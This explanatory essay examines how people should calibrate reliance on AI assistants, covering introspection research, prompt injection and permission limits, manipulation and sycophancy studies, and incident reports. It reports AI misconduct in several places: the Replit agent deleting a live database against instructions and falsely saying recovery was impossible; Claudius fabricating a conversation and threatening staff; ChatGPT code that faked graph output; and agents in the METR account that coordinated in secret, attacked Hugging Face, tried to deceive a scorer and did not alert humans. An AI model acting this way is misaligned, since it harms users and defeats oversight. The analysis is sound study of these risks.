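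Rubin and colleagues also found that a simple program can detect the trace of such a change even in an untrained network. Finding the altered sentence may therefore take very little self-knowledge, and success at it doesn't imply that the model can explain its reasoning. All these experiments used artificial disturbances, so they don't show how often an assistant is wrong when it says it is curious or tired in an ordinary chat.

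In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an irrelevant word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the model's activations beforehand, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and in the two examples shown it made up a reason for thinking of it.

### Whether it is sure

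Asking for a probability can be useful with the best models, although the behavioural tests described earlier found many models that didn't act on the confidence they stated. A probability may also be more informative than a "yes" or "no". Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Ferrara tested, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, whether or not its computation had been changed, but it tended to state less confidence in that answer after a change. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the altered trial about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

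"Are you sure?" is a worse question, particularly from a user who has just said that the answer looks wrong. Chua and Evans used this as one of their hints. It led models to abandon answers that were usually right, and their reasoning almost never gave the user's doubt as the cause. A user who pictures a person reconsidering would assume that the model had changed its answer after rechecking it.

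Models seem to have some internal basis for telling what they know. According to ht0324's online review of the Anthropic tracing paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch this tendency off. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch it off even if the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then guesses. If this account is right, the riskiest questions are about things that are familiar to a model but that it knows little about.

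### Facts about itself

People know a good deal about themselves because they remember much of their lives, but an assistant has no comparable memory of its training. Its weights don't list the documents it was trained on, and most of that text was written before the finished product existed. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting itself. The company may also change the product's tools and limits later. An assistant can report these correctly if its instructions describe them or it can look them up. Otherwise it has to rely on what is typical of such products.

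In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming the deletion and calling it unacceptable.

Lemkin then asked about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He later reported that the rollback had worked. The account of the agent's words is his own, but The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

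The agent's answer would have been reasonable for many databases, where deleted data is gone unless somebody kept a copy. But whether this database could be restored depended on how Replit had built its product. A user could expect an employee responsible for the system to know the answer. A user who believed the agent, however, could have given up the data, when they could have checked by reading the guide or trying the rollback.

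The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A person might well say this after such a mistake, but it may be no better evidence of the cause than a dog's guilty look. Replit's fixes did not depend on this explanation. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

### People misreport their reasons too

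People may be no better at explaining their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of what they do and give plausible explanations instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which a model detects that something has happened and then gives a made-up account of what it was.

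The reply is right that people also give false explanations, and that a false explanation needn't be a lie. But people have had a lifetime to learn how far to trust each other's explanations. They know that a colleague's account of why he missed a meeting is usually more reliable than his account of why he dislikes a rival. This experience doesn't transfer to a model that explains a sum using the method children learn but computes it another way.

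People's explanations of their behavior are also checked differently from models'. A person's explanation can be compared with what witnesses saw and what the person did before, and someone who gives a false one may be held accountable later. These checks are weaker for an assistant, which may have no memory of the last conversation and no reputation to lose. But anyone can test a model's explanation by opening a new conversation and changing one detail. The equivalent test for a shopper choosing stockings would be to rearrange the pairs and repeat the choice with no memory of the first one, which is impossible.

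Ferrara observes that an experimenter can set a particular representation in a model whose weights are available and then ask the model about it, which cannot be done with a person's brain. Singh and colleagues think that researchers should therefore expect evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour before crediting models with introspection. Few users can gather evidence about mechanism themselves.

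### Which questions are worth asking

Asking an assistant why it recommended something is useful when the answer gives the user something to check, such as a clause in a contract or a side effect of a drug. The user can then judge the reason on its merits, whether or not it produced the recommendation. The reason also gives some indication of what the assistant would recommend in a very similar case.

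Suppose a user mentions liking one of two builders, and the assistant recommends that builder. Asking "Did my opinion influence you?" is much less informative than describing both builders in a new conversation without stating a preference. If the choice matters, this test is worth repeating several times, since answers vary by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that explanations also vary between runs, so a single explanation is weak evidence.

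A user who wants to know how sure an assistant is does best to ask for a probability before expressing any doubt. If the answer matters, a calculation or an independent source is a better check than asking the assistant to reconsider. Questions about its memory, tools and permissions are better answered by the product's documentation, its settings or a harmless trial. An ordinary user has no outside way to check what an assistant says about its feelings or other inner states.

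The timing of a check matters most when an assistant reports whether a step can be undone. A user who is wrongly told "yes" beforehand may discover the error only after the data is gone, while one who is wrongly told "no" after an accident can still try the recovery function.

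## Reliance when someone is trying to exploit it

Most of the evidence so far comes from situations that nobody set up to cause harm. Suppose that one input in 10,000 makes an assistant act differently from the person its user imagines it to be, and that this costs the user $1,000 each time. If inputs arrive by chance, the average loss is only $0.10 per use. But an opponent who can find the bad input and deliver it causes the full $1,000 loss every time.

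A good record in ordinary use gives little warning that someone could exploit the assistant. If a bad input turns up by chance once in 10,000 uses, someone who has used the assistant 5,000 times still has about a 61% chance of never having met it. Even a user who knew that rate exactly could infer little from it about how hard the input is to find on purpose.

An opponent who doesn't know the input can search for it. If each try succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

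1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* is 1 in 10,000, an opponent needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of success, which is a lot for a person but not for a program. They can also reach many people at once. If a trap on a web page works on 2% of the assistants that read it, it catches about 2,000 out of 100,000. The average loss for users whose assistants read that page is $20, or 200 times the average loss in ordinary use.

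Some opponents exploit the ways in which an assistant differs from a person. Others exploit the user's own picture of the assistant.

### Why an assistant can take an email for an order

An employer can usually let a secretary open the post. A stranger might write with instructions to send the firm's accounts to some address, but the secretary knows that the sender has no authority to give orders. A fraudster would have to deceive the secretary about who was asking.

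A language model has no fully reliable way to keep track of who wrote each part of its input. An app that summarises email puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Text in an email that looks like an instruction can therefore affect the model much as a real instruction would. Security specialists call it prompt injection when an outsider exploits this. The outsider can do so without access to the assistant, by putting text where the assistant will read it.

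In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in which databases run commands that attackers have entered as data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model makes no such distinction internally. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or by marking which parts of the text are data. Because these measures add a distinction that isn't built into the technology, David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

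Blocking suspicious phrases is a particularly weak defence because an attacker can always reword them once the originals stop working.

Newer models resist these attacks much better, but how much better depends on the environment. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A programmer who had seen the model only in that environment would have had no reason to expect attacks to succeed elsewhere.

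In these figures, persistence helped the attacker less than the formula for repeated tries predicts. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would have given an 86% chance of at least one success after only ten. Some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

A few months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5 when both models used extended thinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust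 model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

Ordinary users of such models therefore face much less risk than they did a year ago. But attacks may still sometimes work, even though none succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If attacks worked 1% of the time, 129 independent trials would produce no successes about 27% of the time. Real attackers also choose what to try, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents, assistants that can take actions such as sending messages.

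### Limiting what an attack can cost

Some pressures that sway people, such as a user's insistence on something false, also sway models, so someone who thinks of a model as a person will foresee part of the risk.

Thinking of an AI assistant as a secretary is more misleading when the user is deciding what to let it do. Employers reasonably give a secretary more responsibility after years of good work, because that record includes the secretary's judgement about strangers' letters. An AI assistant may have an equally good record without ever having read an email written to mislead it.

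In a post, David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker could do anything the assistant's tools allow. In security terms, the assistant is a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can induce to misuse powers the outsider lacks. The post recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't make payments from the user's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to make them while reading a stranger's email. Ordinary software should enforce this limit, because an email that can mislead the model might also mislead it about the rule.

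If an attack succeeds with probability *a*, and *M* is the largest loss that the assistant's permissions allow, the expected loss from the attack is at most

*a* × *M*

Better training lowers *a*, but attackers will keep looking for ways to raise it. Tighter permissions lower *M*, which attackers can't raise by rewording the attack. With *a* at 2% and *M* at $1,000, the expected loss is at most $20. A payment limit of $50 reduces that maximum to $1, and even an attack that always worked could cost no more than $50.

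The limit makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer pay a large invoice that arrives by email without asking the user. But it protects the user even if they don't have an accurate theory of language models. The NCSC gave similar advice about agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off environment. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

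### Helpful manners and hidden aims

Permissions offer less protection when someone exploits users through the assistant's advice. A company or a fraudster could set up an assistant to serve an aim hidden from its users, who would then carry out the harmful action themselves.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI agents could manipulate the decisions of 233 people. Participants considered three imaginary situations, either about buying something or about an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One group talked to a neutral agent that tried to help them. A second group talked to an agent instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option. A third group's agent had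 the same instructions and a set of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
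| Financial: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

The added tactics did not make people switch more often, so a hidden aim was enough to cause the harm. The agent mostly used agreeable tactics. In the emotional situations, it tried to make the person feel good in 45.8% of its replies and guilty in only 5.1%.

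People often judge an adviser's intentions by how helpful the adviser seems. In the emotional situations, this would have been almost useless for detecting the agent with a hidden aim. Suppose that one assistant in ten is like that agent and the rest are like the neutral one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an assistant has a hidden aim, given that the user found it helpful, is

(0.1 × 0.864) / (0.1 × 0.864 + 0.9 × 0.871) ≈ 9.9%

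The user's good impression has lowered the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Participants had nothing of their own at stake, and might have been more careful with real money or a real quarrel. The researchers also didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. Because the team had told the agents to manipulate participants, the results show what an assistant with a hidden aim can do, but not how many products have one.

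### Which kinds of manipulation people notice

In web design, a "dark pattern" is a design that leads people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as hiding the way to cancel a subscription. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply the term to manipulative or deceptive behaviour in conversation, whether or not anybody intended it. They showed 34 regular users of language models 11 scenarios, each with two replies to the same request, only one of which contained a dark pattern. They asked whether either reply felt manipulative, without mentioning that one was meant to be.

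| Dark pattern | Participants who noticed it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Recommending products that the user hadn't asked about | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padding an answer to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |

These counts are rough, since the paper elsewhere implies that 25 people recognised the flattery, perhaps including some who saw it only after an explanation. The participants were all under 30, so the results may not apply to older or less experienced users. The test also made manipulation easier to spot, since users don't normally see a neutral reply next to a manipulative one or have an interviewer asking about manipulation.

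Picturing a chatbot as a person helps explain the pattern. People would be suspicious of a friend who suddenly tried to sell them something or a stranger who claimed a false qualification, and they were suspicious of chatbots that did the same. But people expect compliments and long answers from somebody kind and thorough.

In one scenario, a user who had stopped taking medication said they felt they were on a spiritual path, and the assistant congratulated them. One participant found this reply "heart-warming". The participant didn't wonder whether stopping might be wrong, or feel deceived, until they read the other reply, which advised speaking to a healthcare provider. They had thought of the assistant as kind, which made its approval seem like a reason to feel safe.

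Another participant assumed almost the opposite, calling a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact" that left "no room for deception or manipulation". Seeing the reply as neutral information hid the manipulation just as effectively as seeing it as kindness.

Noticing a dark pattern didn't always put people off, either. Eight of those who recognised the flattery still preferred the flattering reply, while only one of those who recognised the product promotion preferred the promotional reply. A person can enjoy a compliment without believing it, so preferring flattery isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one if the compliment affects a decision.

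### Flattery and the wish to come back

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured whether sycophancy, their term for excessive agreement or flattery, affects decisions. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

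The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving assistant over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the approving group's ratings were than the disapproving group's, on seven-point scales.

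| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the imagined conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and in 50% after an approving one.

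The studies had no neutral group, so some of the difference comes from the disapproving replies. In the live chats, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The real conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The effect on participants' judgement is clear, but the live experiment doesn't show how often their judgement was worse.

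A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The approving content affected them even in a machine-like tone, so making an assistant sound less human may not protect them much. Training a model to be warmer, however, could also change its advice.

Labelling the reply as AI rather than human made people trust it less, but it influenced them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often called the flattering assistants "objective" or "fair", and according to the earlier version of the paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often whether the assistant had approved or disapproved.

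Even if an assistant has no motive to flatter, as a user who denies that it has a mind may conclude, its replies can still serve somebody's purpose. In Sabour's experiment, the researchers wrote that purpose into the assistant's instructions. In a commercial product, it might come from an advertiser or from a company that wants people to keep using the service. Asking whether the assistant means well doesn't reveal such a purpose, and a user who thinks of the assistant as a calculator may never ask about motives.

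People in the live chats rated the flattering assistant's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. These ratings support the earlier suggestion that training on approval could unintentionally strengthen flattery, and judging models by how often people return could have the same effect. This is not strictly adversarial pressure, because nobody is trying to make reliance fail, but experience is unlikely to correct the problem. A user who loses money to a planted instruction may notice the loss, while one who doesn't apologise to a friend after an approving chat may only remember the advice as good.

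## Reports from deployed assistants and agents

Companies, users and outside investigators sometimes write up noticeable failures. These reports cover assistants doing real work for weeks or months, which few experiments do. But once people know what a system did, they can find a human motive for almost anything. The Replit agent that deleted a live database wrote that it had panicked. People might have called it cautious if it had refused to touch the database, or ashamed if it had hidden the deletion.

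By Bayes' rule, an outcome supports picturing an AI system as a person only if that picture made the outcome more likely than other pictures did. If the picture fits deletion, refusal and concealment equally well, none of them supports it, and users can't learn from it what to guard against. A fairer test is what someone with that picture would have predicted beforehand. For past cases, that prediction has to be reconstructed, which is most reliable where nearly everyone would expect the same of a person, such as that they know whether they have a body.

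### People who have used assistants for a long time

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at one American research university for an hour each between May and September 2025. Fifteen of the students were not native English speakers. All but one of the 36 used language models, mostly ChatGPT. The researchers then counted how many students mentioned each kind of problem or habit.

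Almost all participants (35) had received made-up information from a model. To protect themselves, 31 checked answers against other sources and 35 set limits on what they would use a model for. When describing the model, 28 treated it as a tool, 25 treated it as something like a person, and 20 switched between the two. One student said the model was "just a mathematical framework" and could not be trusted, but also called it "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it.

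Viana and colleagues interpret the switching as a way of managing risk. Thinking of the model as a tool keeps expectations low, while thinking of it as a person makes correcting it more bearable. They warn that a design that forces one view on users could take away something that helps them cope. But they also suggest that users forgive the model's mistakes more easily when they think of it as a person, which could lead them to rely on it too much. Interviews can't measure either effect, and the study doesn't show whether students who switched made better decisions.

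The student who thanked the model treated it like a person when being polite but like a tool when deciding whether to trust it, so the person-like view did almost no harm. Another student's experience was more worrying. ChatGPT wrote this student code for a graph that stayed the same whatever data went in, because the model had added a function that generated the output the student wanted to see. Few people would expect this of a colleague, because it would be fraud, or of a calculator, because calculators don't invent data. The student found the problem because the graph didn't respond to new data, a check that works whether the user thinks of the model as a person or a tool.

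Afterwards, the student went back to documentation and used the model only as a last resort. Many others had also stopped using a model for particular tasks after it failed at them. What people learn this way about a model's limits can go out of date when a company changes the model.

### Updates that keep the same name

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate program, because she still trusts it about elderly patients.

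In one experiment, paid online workers had to say whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the new version made no new errors. If it made new errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern.

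The payoffs show how large the loss can be. A worker who knows the old pattern accepts only the 80% of recommendations that are right, and earns an average of

0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round

Suppose that the new version's errors, on 15% of objects, all fall where Marvin used to be right. A worker who hasn't noticed the change still accepts recommendations on the same 80% of objects, and now earns

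0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round

A worker with an accurate picture of the new version would earn 3.4 cents per round, so the regret is 3.2 cents per round, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

Someone who thinks of Marvin as a colleague gaining experience would not expect this, since people seldom lose a skill while improving at the same job. But a program can get worse at some cases while improving overall. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of simple prediction programs on real data, giving the second program in each pair 25 times as many examples. In the worst case, predicting deaths in hospital, the second program was more accurate overall but kept only 40% of the first one's correct answers.

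An update can also change an assistant's character. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company began releasing in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't announce the change prominently because it expected the difference to be subtle. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

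OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked helpful but together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

People expect a friend's character to stay much the same over a few days. If the friend suddenly praised all their plans, they might suspect that the friend wanted a favour. Someone who thought of ChatGPT this way would have had no reason to expect it to start praising them like that. When it did, they would have wrongly looked for a motive, or they might have thought they deserved the praise.

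Yet judging the model as one would judge a person helped testers at OpenAI notice a change that the company had no test for. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company doesn't say how often testers have the same feeling about harmless updates, so the case doesn't show how much weight such impressions deserve.

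A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

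Willison (2026) highlights one of the three. Anthropic had meant the software to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

That describes the symptom well, and users were right that something had gone wrong. But the comparison with a person suggests the wrong remedies, such as reminding the system of what it had said earlier or telling it to concentrate. Starting a new session would presumably have worked better, but nothing about human forgetfulness would lead a user to try it.

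### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and they described it as a "digital agent".

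Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a small shop at Anthropic, lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Someone who pictured it as an over-obliging shopkeeper could have predicted the discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, whereas an obliging shopkeeper would have sold the drinks, as would a greedy one.

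On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

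On 1 April, Claudius's notes described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After giving staff this explanation, Claudius went back to running the shop.

A human shopkeeper might well offer to deliver something in person, so the anthropomorphic model fits the offer but wrongly suggests that the goods will arrive. Someone relying on that model would also have no reason to expect a shopkeeper to be mistaken about having a body. The persona selection model makes the episode less surprising, because it allows for a network slipping from one character into another, but it didn't predict when the slip would happen or that it would end within a day. Claudius gave an explanation that accounted for everything but was false, and Anthropic says it doesn't know what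 set the episode off or how Claudius recovered.

Anthropic's later report with the same main title, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

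In a human business, a second person can catch mistakes because they have different experience. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad deals independently, only 1% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% still do. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. For example, a staff member had to point out that a contract they were about to make for the future price of onions was illegal in the United States. Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than giving it a boss.

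### One employee or seven hundred copies

The same question arose on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant them to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. In less than a week, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

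Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check their method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

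METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
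| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to learn about the scorer for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Someone who pictured one employee taking an unfair test could have predicted some of this, because people cheat on tests and make excuses. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

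Other behaviour would have been harder to predict. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but METR noticed none of these urging others to do the work that would help everyone. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

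If 700 employees were attacking another company, one of them would probably tell somebody. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody would is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09%

But 700 agents running on two models don't provide 700 independent chances of a report. If a model tends to leave reporting to others, nearly all of its copies may stay silent for the same reason. The copies did not always behave alike, since at least one agent refused to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Still, of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

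Human organisations also keep secrets, and the agents developed some of an organisation's habits, including assigned roles, vetoes and handovers. Thinking of them as an organisation is therefore more accurate than thinking of them as one employee, but it is still misleading if it suggests that the members have different training and loyalties. The agents often understood very terse messages without any background, which METR thinks may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. Someone deciding how many copies to run would be safer asking what would happen if they all made the same mistake than relying on one of them to object.

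METR's evidence about motives is better than an explanation made up afterwards, because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, as the tests with hints showed. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them. The investigation may therefore have had the same problem as the shop, where a model checked the work of another model with the same blind spots.

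### What incident reports can and cannot show

One incident is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. Since July 2026, nobody can safely assume that agents will act separately just because a developer started them separately. But an incident doesn't show how often something happens, because that also depends on how many times it could have happened. One blazer episode in one shop is compatible with such episodes being common or very rare. METR's records are far larger, but they come from agents selected because they had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the attack, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved.

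People also choose which incidents to report. An AI shopkeeper claiming to wear a blazer makes a good story, while a user who follows flattering advice may never know there was anything to report. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for METR's investigation, which left out earlier message boards that agents had used in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions.

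Most reports also lack a controlled comparison. Anthropic changed the shop's models, tools and instructions in the second phase, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one change. Nobody has given ExploitGym's impossible tasks to a comparison group of 700 people, and METR's report has no matching group of agents that couldn't communicate. Bansal and colleagues could separate the effect of new errors from the effect of higher accuracy only because they gave different groups different updates.

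According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Answering the first question would probably require rerunning agents with one condition changed. People who think of the agents as employees could record their predictions before seeing the results.

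## Experiments on changing the user's picture or the system

When a user's picture of an assistant leads to bad decisions, someone can correct the picture, or a developer can change the assistant to fit it. The black-box presentation of Morgan and the labelled images of macaque faces were attempts to correct a picture, and both only partly worked. Later experiments have used short videos to try to correct people's pictures of language models.

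### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three videos based on Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained how a model generates text, the "tool" video covered the tasks models are good for, and the "companion" video described models as social partners with intentions. Each lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an account of how models learn from data.

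In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Average rating | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
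| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings even for capacities it hadn't mentioned. But the machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower ratings compared with no video. Ratings for emotions had little room to fall, although those for cognitive capacities could have fallen much further.

People who watched the tool video also trusted models' outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). The tool and machine videos both made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Calling a model a tool therefore does little to make people cautious, and someone who stops seeing it as person-like may end up trusting it more.

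Nine months later, the team showed the videos to 604 other people and found much the same effect on beliefs. The team also measured reliance by having participants answer eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One self-contradictory response included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is banned.

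Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with no reliable difference between the groups, except that the machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

This extra suspicion could not do much for accuracy in the experiment, because Theta's contradictory responses were right half of the time. If people agree with a share *a* of them regardless of which are right, their accuracy is

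0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 50%

whatever *a* is. Outside the laboratory, contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, and the same suspicion would then be useful.

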